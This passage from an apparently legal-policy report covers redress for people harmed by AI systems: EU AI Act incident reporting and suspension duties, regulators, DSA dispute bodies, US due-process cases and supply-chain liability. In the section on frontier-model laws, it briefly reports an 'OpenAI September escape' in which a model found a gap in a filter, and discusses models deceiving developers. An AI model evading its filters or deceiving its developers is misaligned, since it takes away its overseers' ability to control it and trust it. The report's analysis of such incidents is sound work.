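Under Article 20, a provider with reason to think that its high-risk system breaches the Act must immediately bring it into conformity, withdraw it, disable it or recall it. Withdrawal keeps a system from reaching new customers, while a recall takes it away from existing ones or disables it. If the benefits software is dangerous, withdrawing it would protect other authorities about to buy it, but only recalling or disabling it would help the applicants whose claims it is already deciding. The provider must also tell its distributors and, where applicable, its deployers.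 If the system presents a risk, the provider must investigate the causes and inform the authorities.

Under Article 26, a deployer that has reason to think that using a system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend use. It must also inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the public body that polices products on sale. The duty has no exception for the cost of manual processing. Deployers still have some room for judgement, because the Act takes its definition of risk from EU product law, which concerns dangers beyond what is reasonable and acceptable. But a deployer cannot wait until a fault is 56% likely just because suspension starts to save money at that point.

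Article 26 also requires deployers to keep any of the system's automatic logs they control for at least six months. That minimum may be too short for a fault like the double counting, which could go unnoticed for years. The authority should keep logs for as long as it might have to reopen the decisions, subject to data protection law.

### What counts as a serious incident, and who reports it

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents. The definition, which the European Commission's draft guidelines of September 2025 reproduce, covers malfunctions that lead *indirectly* to harm as well as those that cause it directly. The harm must be one of the following:

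- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

It isn't clear that 500 wrongly refused benefits would qualify as a serious incident. If the software discriminated by nationality, the provider would probably have to report it as a breach of fundamental rights. Counting wages twice is harder to classify because national law usually determines who gets a benefit. However, a refusal that caused someone to go without medicine might count as indirect harm to health. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) identifies the difficulty of applying the threshold uniformly as a key problem with the rules.

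The deadline depends on the kind of incident, and it runs from when the provider, or where applicable the deployer, becomes aware of it.

| Incident | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| A widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

These deadlines are outer limits. In an ordinary case, the provider must report as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. It can send an incomplete report first and complete it later, so uncertainty about the details does not justify missing the deadline.

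A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If it can't reach the provider, it takes over the provider's reporting duties. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, the draft guidelines would treat a provider as unreachable if it doesn't answer within 24 hours. This is sensible for a two-day deadline, because a deployer that waited longer could use up most of the time before it knew it had to write the report.

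Some providers already report incidents under other EU laws. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* explains that in sectors with equivalent duties, such as critical infrastructure, only breaches of fundamental rights would need a report under Article 73. Other incidents would go through the sector's own channels. This avoids duplicate paperwork but means no single authority's count of reports will include every serious AI incident.

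The provider must also investigate the incident, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before doing any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. An engineer who wants to help applicants quickly might overwrite the faulty version and destroy the best evidence of what went wrong. Saving a complete copy of the software, its settings and its logs lets the authority revert at once while preserving evidence for investigators.

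### What the authorities can do

The market surveillance authority has seven days from receiving a report to take appropriate measures. Suppose the benefits authority discovers a reportable fault in its software that harms 12 people each working day. If the software's provider takes the full 15 days to report the fault and the market surveillance authority takes the full seven to respond, those 22 days could include 16 working days, and the software could harm 192 more people. The deployer therefore needs to decide for itself whether to stop using the software.

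If a regulator has sufficient reason to think an AI system presents a risk, Article 79 requires it to evaluate whether the system complies with the Act. If it finds a breach, it must order the operator to correct, withdraw or recall the system within a set period of up to 15 working days. If the operator does too little, the regulator must take provisional measures, which can include banning the system from its national market. These measures count as justified across the EU if neither the Commission nor another member state's regulator objects within three months, or within 30 days if the case involves a prohibited practice.

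*Article 82*, reproduced on the legal website RGPD, covers systems that comply with every requirement but are still dangerous. After an evaluation under Article 79 and consultation with the relevant fundamental rights body, the regulator must require the operator to remove the risk without undue delay, within a period that the regulator may set. The article also covers risks to other public interests. It would be useful if the benefits software had passed all its checks but none of them had included an applicant who changed employer.

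Some cases go to the Commission's AI Office instead of a national regulator. Under the AI Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Office supervises most systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company, and those built into very large online platforms and search engines. Providers of such high-risk systems report serious incidents to the Office, which passes the information to the regulator in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. If such a system from a provider in Ireland harms someone in Portugal, the rule requires the Office to inform the Irish regulator, but not the Portuguese one.

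The AI Office can inspect premises, demand access to systems, order companies to preserve data and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. It can also act on complaints from the public under Article 85. But it has up to four months to say whether it will look into a suspected breach when a national regulator asks it to, which seems slow given that a deployer is supposed to suspend a risky system without waiting for anyone.

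### Which of these duties apply now

The Omnibus postponed Articles 20 and 26 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Articles 73, 79 and 82 are outside the sections it postponed, so as written they have applied since 2 August 2026.

This leaves the same gap as with Article 86, because a provider could argue that no system yet counts as high-risk and that it therefore has nothing to report. Regulators also have little to check under Article 79 until the requirements for high-risk systems apply. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* confirm that enforcement of the Act began in August 2026 and that the obligations for high-risk systems come later, but do not explain how Article 73 works until then.

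The same page still lists 2 August 2026 as the cut-off for older systems, although the Omnibus moved that date. It also lists 31 December 2030 as the deadline for public authorities to make their older systems comply, but the correct deadline is 2 August 2030. A benefits office that relied on the page could be almost five months late.

The Commission's guidance on incidents has also been delayed. It was due by 2 August 2025, but the European Commission (2025) did not announce a draft until 26 September, along with a reporting template and a request for comments. Until the high-risk rules take effect, deployers would do well to follow the procedure anyway and include the duties to report and suspend in their contracts.

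### Reporting rules for the most advanced models

The most powerful general-purpose models have separate reporting rules and fall outside the Commission's draft. Act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists deadlines that match those rules: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Companies then send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within the next 60 days.

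California and New York have passed laws for developers of frontier models, the models trained with the most computing power. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended to resemble SB 53, takes effect on 1 January 2027. In February 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published a common reporting framework, a voluntary template that governments can adopt for AI incidents of any kind.

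| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | OECD framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A "critical safety incident" involving a frontier model | A similar list of incidents | Actual harm from AI, or an event that could plausibly lead to it |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | None |
| Recipient | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Whichever body adopts the template |
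| Can affected people report? | Yes, through a public channel | Yes, through a public channel | It depends on that body |

Few of the people in this report could use the public reporting channels. SB 53 covers theft of a model or loss of control over it only if someone dies or is injured. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, and models that deceive their developers in ways that materially increase such a risk. A wrongly refused benefit fits none of these categories. Even OpenAI's September escape might not qualify. It caused no known injury, and it is debatable whether finding a gap in a filter amounts to deceiving the developer.

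New York's shorter deadline gives officials more time to respond than California's, although the first report will probably contain less. The OECD framework could guide what reports contain. Its 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory, cover details including the harm, the people affected and the system involved. If regulators in different places asked for the same information, they could compare incidents even if their deadlines differed.

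### When a report leaves out the most important fact

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman, throwing her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her too and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise staff met California's Department of Motor Vehicles the next day and tried to show officials a video. A law firm that Cruise later hired found that a poor internet connection had probably kept the officials from seeing it clearly, and that the staff never mentioned the dragging. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, three weeks after the crash. Among its reasons, it said the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise halted its driverless cars nationwide and recalled the software in 950 vehicles. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay $112,500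 to settle a case with the state's Public Utilities Commission over the information the company had withheld.

The omission mattered because another driver had caused the first collision, but Cruise's software caused the dragging. Officials who heard only about the collision could reasonably have seen no urgent need to take the other cars off the road. An incident form should therefore ask for everything the system did until it reached a safe state, and the company should hand over the original recordings and logs with its summary.

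The EU is still right to allow incomplete first reports, since a company may not know the cause of an incident within two days. But the report should state what information is missing and when the company will supply it. Act legal says one would expect the European template to include a clear field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final.

Regulators also need to ask follow-up questions. OpenAI disclosed its July incident to the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch argue that this incident was reportable under EU law but that future ones may not be. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where these had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices.

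Uuk reports that three civil society groups, joined by researchers and members of the European Parliament, have called on the Commission in an open letter to use its full range of powers, from evaluating models to removing them from the market. They also warn that the most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves, and ask the EU to develop the capacity to verify those claims. Cruise's meeting supports their case, because the officials would have learned about the dragging much sooner if they had obtained and watched the complete video themselves.

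## Regulators, ombudsmen, dispute bodies and courts

The law obliges companies to report serious incidents to regulators. The people harmed can also approach a regulator, and some can go to an ombudsman, a dispute body or a court. An ombudsman investigates complaints against public bodies or the firms in one sector, usually free of charge. The dispute bodies discussed here are organisations that EU regulators have certified to rule on disagreements between online platforms and their users.

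### When to leave the internal process

The benefits authority's own review is normally the quickest way to correct a wrong wage figure, because its staff hold the file and can release the money. An applicant has good reason to go elsewhere if the authority misses its deadline, if waiting would do harm that back pay cannot undo, or if the reviewer cannot give her what she wants. For example, if she objects to how the software treats everyone who changes jobs, she will gain little from a second reviewer who can only correct the file of one applicant.

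A person harmed by an AI system can lose a case by taking it to an outside body too late. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), the dispute body Appeals Centre Europe accepts cases about removed posts and suspended accounts only if the platform acted within the last six months. A user who waits seven months for Instagram to answer an internal complaint can no longer take the case there. People can also go too early, since many ombudsmen turn them away until the firm has had a chance to reply, and some courts expect claimants to use up their administrative appeals first. Arkansas made that argument when people sued over its home-care algorithm, but the state's supreme court rejected it, as Pi and colleagues report. It is safest to file the internal complaint at once, note the outside deadline, and ask the outside body whether it takes urgent cases early.

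Which body can help the applicant depends on what went wrong, and she may need more than one. If her file contains someone else's wages, a data protection authority can order the benefits authority to correct it. If the file is right but the benefits authority misapplied the eligibility rules, she needs a benefits tribunal or a court, because a data protection authority cannot award her the benefit. If the software itself breaches the AI Act, a market surveillance authority can make the provider fix it.

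| | Cost to the person | Speed | Binding force | Access to the system | Power to change the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection authority | Free | An update within three months; investigations can take years | Its orders bind | Can demand information and inspect premises | Can order changes or ban the use of the data |
| Market surveillance authority | The AI Act sets no fee | No deadline for answering the person | Its orders bind, but it need not rule on her case | Documentation, data sets and, under conditions, source code | Can order repair, withdrawal or recall |
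| EU dispute body for platforms | Free at present | 90 days, or 180 if the case is very complex | None | Whatever the platform sends | None |
| Sector ombudsman | Usually free | Usually months | Varies; some rulings bind the firm if the complainant accepts them | Usually the firm's records | Often limited to recommendations or a referral to the regulator |
| Court | Often high | Months to years | Binding | Can order disclosure | Can halt a system or strike down the rule behind it |

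### Complaints to regulators

Article 77 of the GDPR lets a person complain to a data protection authority where she lives or works, or where she thinks the breach happened. If the company has its main base in another EU country, the authority there usually leads the investigation. The authority she complained to must tell her about the complaint's progress or outcome, and she can take that authority to court if it tells her nothing for three months. She doesn't have to complain to the company first, and she can sue the company at the same time.

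The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in 2023 that courts must fully review an authority's decision on a complaint, so the authority can't satisfy the law merely by sending a reply. In 2024, however, it held that an authority that finds a breach does not always have to impose a fine or another corrective measure, for instance if the company has already dealt with the problem. A complainant who wants compensation has to get it from the company, in court if necessary.

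The AI Act's complaint right is broader but gives the complainant less. RGPD's *Right to lodge a complaint with a market surveillance authority* reproduces Article 85, which lets any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach complain. Both a trade union and the landlord whose tenants lost their benefits could use it. The authority must take the complaint "into account" in its supervision and handle it under its own procedures. The article sets no deadline, does not require the authority to report the outcome and gives the complainant no right to a decision on their case. Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* shows the same wording in the consolidated text of July 2026, so the AI Omnibus did not change it.

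This treats the complainant more as an informant than as a party to a dispute. The drafters assumed that she had other remedies. The European Commission's *Recital 170* explains that EU and national law already protect people whom AI systems harm, and that the new right adds to those protections. That is true for someone refused a benefit, who can appeal, but less so for a job applicant who never learns why software rejected him.

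In return, the authority can obtain far more evidence than the applicant could. The European Commission says authorities can obtain a provider's documentation, data sets and source code, although the Act allows access to source code only when the authority needs it to assess compliance and other tests have proved insufficient. A useful complaint under Article 85 would therefore focus on evidence that points to a fault in the system, such as the date of an update or several refusals with the same error. The applicant should pursue her own refusal separately. Until the high-risk rules take effect in December 2027, complaints will be easier to sustain if they concern duties that already apply, such as the Act's ban on certain practices.

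### The route for users of online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) offers the most developed sequence of remedies for automated decisions by private companies. Platforms use software to find, remove and demote posts and to suspend accounts, and the Act gives users three successive protections:

1. Under Article 17, the platform must state its reasons. It has to identify the restriction, the facts, the law or house rule it applied, whether it used automated means, and how the user can challenge the decision.
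2. Under Article 20, the user has at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. The platform can't leave the decision on that complaint to software alone.
3. Under Article 21, the user can take the dispute to any certified body that covers it.

People who reported a post that the platform left up have the same rights. Article 21, as given in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, includes complaints that the internal system has not resolved, but does not require people to complain internally before going to a dispute body.

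The internal stage corrects by far the most decisions. According to the European Commission, platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally since the Act began to apply. Maynard calculates in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, using the platforms' own reports, that very large platforms decided 45.3 million complaints in the second half of 2025 and at least partly reversed the original decision in 39.1% of them. These figures need some caution because a few companies dominate them. Google Search alone logged 17.8 million complaints.

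Very few disputes go beyond the platforms' internal complaint systems. Appeals Centre Europe, which covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest, received just over 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026. At the pace of late 2025, that is about one for every 3,800 complaints that platforms decided internally. There are ten other certified bodies, but they would have to receive far more disputes to change that ratio substantially. Many users also choose the wrong body. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that the Berlin body User Rights rejected 4,281 of the 8,749 cases it received, about half of them because they fell outside Article 21. Appeals Centre Europe doesn't rule on whether content is illegal, but Impress Dispute Resolutions (2026), which opened in September, handles illegal content, including deepfakes.

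### Rulings without evidence

About 12,400 of the disputes sent to Appeals Centre Europe were eligible, and by the end of March it had decided more than 10,200. It found for the user in 88% of them. This looks like a damning result for the platforms, but in most of those cases nobody at the Centre had seen the disputed content:

| Outcome, April 2025 to March 2026 | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Overturned after reviewing the content | 1,714 |
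| Upheld after reviewing the content | 1,193 |
| Decided for the user because the platform sent no content | 7,378 |

When the Centre could review the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. It disagreed in 52% of cases about posts that platforms had removed and 63% of cases about posts they had left up. As with American insurers, these rates depend on who brings cases. For example, more than 1,000 of the disputes came from three civil society groups that look for hate speech, and the Centre sided with them in 68% of the cases it could review.

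People whose accounts are suspended fare worst. They brought 44% of the eligible disputes, and they can lose income, photographs and contact with friends. The Centre asks the platform for the last post that broke the rules, but by March it had received the relevant content and ruled in fewer than 150 of over 5,000 eligible suspension cases. Platforms sometimes said they could not find the post or sent only the user's profile text. The Centre overturned 35% of the suspensions it did review. That rate is weak evidence about the rest, because the platforms determined which cases the Centre could examine.

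According to *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*, YouTube said it could not share users' data with the Centre without further privacy safeguards, and it began sending content after the two sides agreed on data sharing. Another dispute body, User Rights, has also lacked information from platforms. Eder and colleagues report that it did not have the necessary information in 66% of its decisions on restricted content where it had expected the platform to supply it.

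### What a non-binding ruling achieves

Platforms must engage in good faith with a certified body's dispute process, but they may refuse to follow the result, so the body cannot force them to restore anything. *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) explains that legislators chose this because experts feared that binding rulings would privatise the courts.

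How often platforms follow a dispute body's recommendations depends heavily on the company. User Rights found that platforms ended up treating content as it had recommended in 64.9% of cases overall, but in nearly 90% at TikTok and only about 13% at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. These figures include cases where User Rights agreed with the platform, so the platform had nothing to change. The share of complainants who got what they asked for is more informative: 69% at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and under 7% at Meta. Eder and Russo, who reported these figures, work for User Rights, and their co-authors work for a firm that sells moderation software. They therefore have an interest in platforms taking part, but nobody else has published comparable figures by platform.

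Appeals Centre Europe has much poorer data, because platforms often don't report what they did after a ruling. RTÉ reported that Meta had implemented about half of the rulings it had responded to by August 2025. That share excludes every ruling Meta ignored, so it isn't directly comparable with the 7% figure. Of more than 1,000 decisions in the three civil society groups' cases, the Centre knows of only a handful that platforms carried out.

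In one case from March 2026, a media charity complained about a TikTok video in which someone had used AI to make a newsreader appear to say false things about the war in Ukraine. The Centre found that the video broke TikTok's rules, but it was still online in mid-April. In another case, Facebook had removed an artistic nude by a Czech photographer. The Centre disagreed with the removal, and Meta restored the picture about three months after the photographer complained.

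Filing a dispute can still help, because the platform has to look at the case again. In 35.8% of the cases User Rights completed, the platform corrected its decision before any ruling. The share was more than half at one platform and about 2% at another. A favourable ruling also gives the user a reasoned opinion to take to court, and platforms must publish the share of rulings they implement. However, the Centre takes 65 days on average, which is a long wait for someone who lives on income from a suspended account, and the platform may ignore its decision.

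### Who should pay for disputes

The case for dispute bodies rests partly on an experiment that Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec ran in 2018 and 2019. Participants played a game that simulated content moderation, and access to an outside dispute process made the platforms' decisions more accurate. The rulings were binding, and complainants paid a noticeable fee. The platform refunded the fee and paid the dispute body only if the complainant won.

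Neither condition was met in practice. The final law made the rulings non-binding and allowed a nominal fee for users, but Sullivan and colleagues found that competition had driven the fee to zero. Appeals Centre Europe announced a €5 charge but never collected it, and Hungary abolished its fee of about €10 in March 2026. Platforms pay whether they win or lose, but users can choose their dispute body, so a body that charges users will lose them to one that doesn't.

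Sullivan and colleagues, who run a working group for platforms on this subject, think the result rewards quantity over quality. A fee refunded to users who win discourages weak cases more than strong ones. With a €10 fee, someone with a 59% chance of winning expects to lose €4.10, and someone with a 5% chance expects to lose €9.50. However, it also deters people who have good cases but can't afford it, and platforms' failure to supply evidence is a more serious problem than frivolous complaints. A better reform would make platforms pay more when they lose or withhold the content, and keep complaints free for users.

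### When the regulator steps in

A regulator can change the procedure for everyone, though it may do nothing for the person who complained. In October 2025, the European Commission provisionally found that Meta made it too hard to report illegal content and to challenge its moderation decisions. The Commission later made Meta's promised changes legally binding and gave the company four months to carry them out, according to its announcement, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* (30 November 2026). Users will reach the reporting tool within two clicks instead of 11 to 20, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026).

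Meta avoided a possible fine by making these commitments. Ströbele Romero (2026) objects in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* that the problem of unjustified account suspensions remains unsolved. Easier forms will bring in more complaints, but they won't make Meta hand over the posts that led to suspensions or follow the rulings.

The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, an external report published in November 2026, examines disagreements over eligibility, fees, information sharing, how platforms tell users about dispute bodies, and whether platforms implement rulings. It recommends common practices and more transparency. The Commission discussed the subject with the largest platforms in October. On 4 December it opened a wider evaluation of the Digital Services Act that covers both internal complaints and dispute bodies, as The Brussels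 Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026) reports.

### An AI ombudsman or a specialist tribunal

Some researchers would prefer a new body that deals only with AI. In 2017, the Oxford scholars Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi called for a trusted third party to investigate automated decisions for people who thought them unfair. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, urged the UK government in 2023 to explore an ombudsman for people affected by AI. George Maliha and colleagues (2021) listed special adjudication systems, modelled on the American programme for vaccine injuries, as one option for handling medical injuries involving AI.

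An AI ombudsman would give people one place to complain when they can't tell whether the employer, the software firm or a data supplier made the mistake. It could employ engineers whom a small complaints office couldn't afford. It would also receive complaints about the same product from people dealing with different organisations, so it could spot faults that each organisation might miss. If 30 employers use a hiring tool that misreads dates, each may receive two complaints and not suspect the tool, while the ombudsman would receive all 60.

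The main objection to a separate body for AI disputes is that most of these disputes are really about something else. Whether the benefits authority wrongly refused an applicant depends on benefits law, which a machine learning specialist may know nothing about. A separate body would also have to decide in every case whether the software counted as AI, which matters very little to someone who can't pay her rent. The British government's 2023 white paper left AI to existing regulators and declined to create new routes to redress at that stage. Australia's financial complaints authority is good evidence for relying on existing bodies. It traced wrongful refusal letters to a faulty status code without being an AI regulator, and its rulings bind a firm if the complainant accepts them.

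But some sectors have no body to handle complaints. Many countries have a financial ombudsman but no equivalent for rejected job applicants, who must go to a tribunal or give up. In 2021 the Australian Human Rights Commission suggested a useful compromise, an AI Safety Commissioner whose work would include giving existing regulators technical expertise. Sector bodies could then keep deciding cases, with help from engineers when they need it, and governments would create a new ombudsman only for sectors without one.

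Whichever design a government chooses, the body's powers matter more than its name. Abiri argues for impartial review with published timelines, access for reviewers, and remedies that correct the rules as well as individual outcomes. The EU's dispute bodies have a time limit, but they lack reliable access and have no power over the rules. An AI ombudsman with the same weaknesses would probably issue many favourable rulings but bring about few changes.

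### Three American cases

Courts have the strongest powers over a public body, but a claimant usually has to see an algorithm to prove that it is wrong. Three groups of Americans avoided this problem by challenging the procedure instead.

Idaho used a formula to set Medicaid care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. When budgets fell and people asked why, the state called the formula a trade secret. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, which began in 2012, the claimants argued that they had no meaningful opportunity to contest the cuts. The federal courts agreed that letters without proper reasons were not enough. In 2016, after the claimants obtained information about how the state built the formula, the trial judge also found it too unreliable to use. A 2017 settlement required a replacement, but Pi and colleagues found that the state had still not fully implemented it in 2026.

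Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* describes a workshop where a woman with severe physical disabilities spoke about how hard it was to challenge decisions by Idaho's Medicaid agency after it automated its assessments. The organisers recommended that agencies require contractors to build in ways to contest decisions and bar them from using trade secrecy to obstruct a challenge. They also said applicants must be able to rely on the criteria in the law, even if the software doesn't include them. If the legal test is whether care is medically necessary, applicants should be able to prove that with facts left out of the formula.

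Houston teachers sued their school district in 2014 over the secret performance scores it used to end contracts. In 2017 a federal judge rejected some of their arguments but let their procedural due process claim go to trial, because they had no way to check that their scores were right. He did not order the software company to reveal its method, reasoning that if a public body can't give people due process while relying on a secret algorithm, the remedy is to overturn the policy and keep the algorithm secret. The district settled that year and agreed not to use the scores to dismiss teachers as long as the teachers could not verify them.

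Arkansas began using its home-care algorithm in 2016, and in 2017 the state supreme court upheld a temporary order against it. Bellovin's *Contestability* points out that the court found the agency had broken the state's law on making regulations by adopting the new method without proper notice. This was a narrower basis than due process, although people often describe the litigation as a due-process victory. The claimants could therefore sue over a problem Citron identified, that programmers make rules that are never published. A lower court struck down the rule behind the algorithm in 2018. The litigation also exposed errors in how the software handled diabetes and cerebral palsy, which nobody would have had to admit if the agency had just restored the claimants' hours.

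Secrecy helped the claimants in Idaho and Houston once they changed their argument. A claimant needs the formula to show that it is inaccurate, but the agency's letter and its refusal to explain are enough to show that she could not find out why her budget fell. Her evidence gets stronger the more firmly the agency insists on secrecy. The argument also works when the software is simple. Bellovin also discusses *Barry v. Lyon* (2016), in which people won after Michigan had denied them food assistance because a database wrongly listed them as wanted for felonies.

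After losing on procedure, an agency might send a clearer letter but keep the same formula, and the constitutional argument works only against public bodies. Change can also take years. Houston's teachers waited about three years and the Arkansas claimants about two, while Idaho's claimants are still waiting after fourteen. At the benefits authority, fourteen years of double-counted wages would mean 7,000 wrong refusals. Claimants therefore need to ask for temporary orders early, and their settlements should include deadlines, progress reports and penalties for delay.

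### How organisations resist

Idaho's conduct fits a wider pattern. Pi and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for words such as "protest", "lawsuit" and "petition" and got 296 results. They added cases from the news and from two earlier academic collections, of 40 and 48 cases. Filtering and removing duplicates left 87 candidates. They added cases to the final set until further ones revealed nothing new, ending with 43. One researcher classified every case and two others each checked half. The researchers disagreed about 12 cases, mostly because the first had missed some evidence.

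They identified six ways organisations push back. The last column of the table lists what a claimant or an outside body could do about each.

| Tactic | Example | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Deny responsibility | Air Canada argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own misleading answers. | Identify every firm involved early and address all of them |
| Deny or play down the harm | New York's police denied an institutional relationship with Clearview AI, which reporters later contradicted. | Dated records, and an investigator who can demand documents |
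| Restrict who may challenge, or where | Clearview AI argued that an Illinois privacy law did not reach a New York company. The court disagreed. | An early ruling on jurisdiction |
| Defend the algorithm | Arkansas officials called theirs "much more objective" than human assessors. | A procedural claim, which can succeed even if the algorithm is accurate |
| Keep the evidence secret | UnitedHealth tried to limit what claimants could learn about its coverage algorithm. | Court-ordered disclosure, or a regulator with access |
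| Concede a little and delay | Amazon continued a contested practice while appealing against a fine. | Deadlines, with penalties that grow until the company complies |

Some of these responses can be legitimate. A company may really have supplied only a tool, and a police officer may have misused an accurate one. But an organisation can make the same argument whether or not it is true, and the person harmed has to spend money to find out.

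Pi and colleagues also found five factors that shaped the outcomes. It helped if the harm was tangible and somebody could trace it to a particular organisation. Coalitions and publicity made it harder for organisations to do nothing. Organisations gave way more readily when they had an easy alternative, as England's government did with teachers' grades. The law had to provide a forum that could enforce its decisions. Finally, how people framed their challenge affected what they could win, as in Idaho.

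A case's strengths did not make up for its weaknesses. Authors who sued Anthropic over pirated books and Europeans who complained about Clearview AI both had well-documented grievances and active support, but only the authors had a court that could make the company pay. Protests against facial recognition in São Paulo's metro also had organised support, but the city had already invested in the system and the harms were still mostly predictions. The most important factor also changed over time, from showing who had caused the harm early on to enforcement after a legal victory.

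These findings are a good guide to what an organisation might do, but a sample of publicised disputes can't show how often organisations resist or which tactic works best. Suppose organisations receive 1,000 complaints about AI, settle 900 quietly and resist 100, and the press reports 40 of the resisted complaints and three of the settled ones. A sample of those 43 would suggest that organisations resist 93% of complaints, when the true figure is 10%. The sample could also overstate how often complainants succeed, since journalists may overlook people who lost early or gave up. Pi and colleagues propose interviews and fieldwork to reach the less visible disputes. Complaint records from ombudsmen and regulators would also help, because they include people whose disputes never reached a newspaper or a court.

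## Who is liable when several firms or an AI agent are involved

A court can order a remedy only against particular defendants, but several firms may have contributed to the same wrong decision. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the "supply chains" behind AI products. One company may supply the computing power, another the data, a third the model and a fourth the finished service, with intermediaries adapting or connecting the parts. The paper lists dispersed responsibility among the ways these chains cause harm.

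When several firms are involved in an AI system, someone who contests its decision has to work out whose conduct to challenge and who must respond. A rejected job applicant, for example, may have missed out on an interview because of a mistake that started several firms up the chain. *From Stem to Stern* (Balayn, Pi and colleagues, 2024), a proposal for a research workshop, calls this the "many hands problem". It also points out that research on contesting AI has mostly ignored harms further up the chain, such as poor working conditions and the environmental effects of data centres, which activists have protested against in Chile, Ireland and the Netherlands.

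### One rejected application

Thornhill's job applicant had fourteen months of experience, but software misread a date and recorded four. Suppose the employer bought its screening tool from a vendor that had built it on another company's language model.

| | Decision | Evidence held | Power to change | Who else to blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | How the model reads dates | Test results, perhaps recent requests | The model, for every vendor using it | The vendor, for not checking the model's answers |
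| Screening vendor | How experience becomes a score | The date as recorded, the score, the software version | The tool, for every employer using it | The model provider for the date, the employer for the cut-off |
| Employer | To interview nobody below 60 | The application and the rejection | The rejection and the cut-off | The vendor, for the score of 55 |
| Recruiter | To confirm the rejection in 15 seconds | A memory of the file, if any | Can ask for a second look | The employer, for the cut-off and the workload |

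Each of these excuses is partly true. The applicant would have got her interview if the model had read the date correctly, if the vendor had checked it, if the employer had set the cut-off at 50, or if the recruiter had read her CV. Courts often ask whether a harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct, and here that test points to all four.

The applicant has a contract that proves fourteen months, but the vendor has a record that shows four. The error becomes visible only when someone compares the two documents. Nobody can find it by working backwards from the score, because different inputs can produce the same output, as Hopkins and colleagues explain. A score of 55 might reflect a misread date or a poor test result.

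She should usually start with the employer, because it is the only firm she knows and it can still offer her an interview. Pi and colleagues advise people to map the supply chain early, so she should also ask the employer to name its suppliers and have them preserve their records. The employer may need these records to explain the score, which is why Colorado's August draft would have required suppliers to share their documentation. The employer should also report the misread date to the vendor so the vendor can fix the tool.

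### A chatbot's false statement

A case can be much simpler when the person harmed has to deal only with the deployer. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt booked flights with Air Canada after his grandmother died. The airline's chatbot told him he could claim its reduced bereavement fare retroactively, which contradicted another page on its website. CTV News' *Air Canada's chatbot gave a B.C. man the wrong information* reports that he applied within a week of buying his ticket, then spent another two and a half months trying to get the money. When he sent a screenshot of the chat, the airline admitted the chatbot had used "misleading words" but still refused to pay.

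Moffatt took his claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small disputes. He had to prove that Air Canada owed him a duty of care, that it had negligently given him false information, and that he had reasonably relied on that information and lost money as a result. The airline denied liability for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The tribunal interpreted this as an argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, which it called "a remarkable submission". It ruled that the airline was responsible for everything on its website.

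Thompson (2024) reports damages of C$650.88 in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*. According to Kiplinger's *Yes, Air Canada Must Pay A Partial Refund For Its Chatbot Error*, interest and fees brought the award to C$812.02, and the airline said it would comply.

Moffatt never had to find out who built the chatbot or why it was wrong, so the decision is encouraging for customers but a weak guide to later cases. The technology lawyer Barry Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, regrets that the decision says so little about why the airline was negligent. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the chatbot, and Sookman notes a report that it did not use AI at all. He suggests that the airline might have defended itself by describing how it trained and tested the software. A more careful company might therefore win a similar case, leaving its customer to bear the loss from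 an equally false answer.

### A software vendor as the employer's agent

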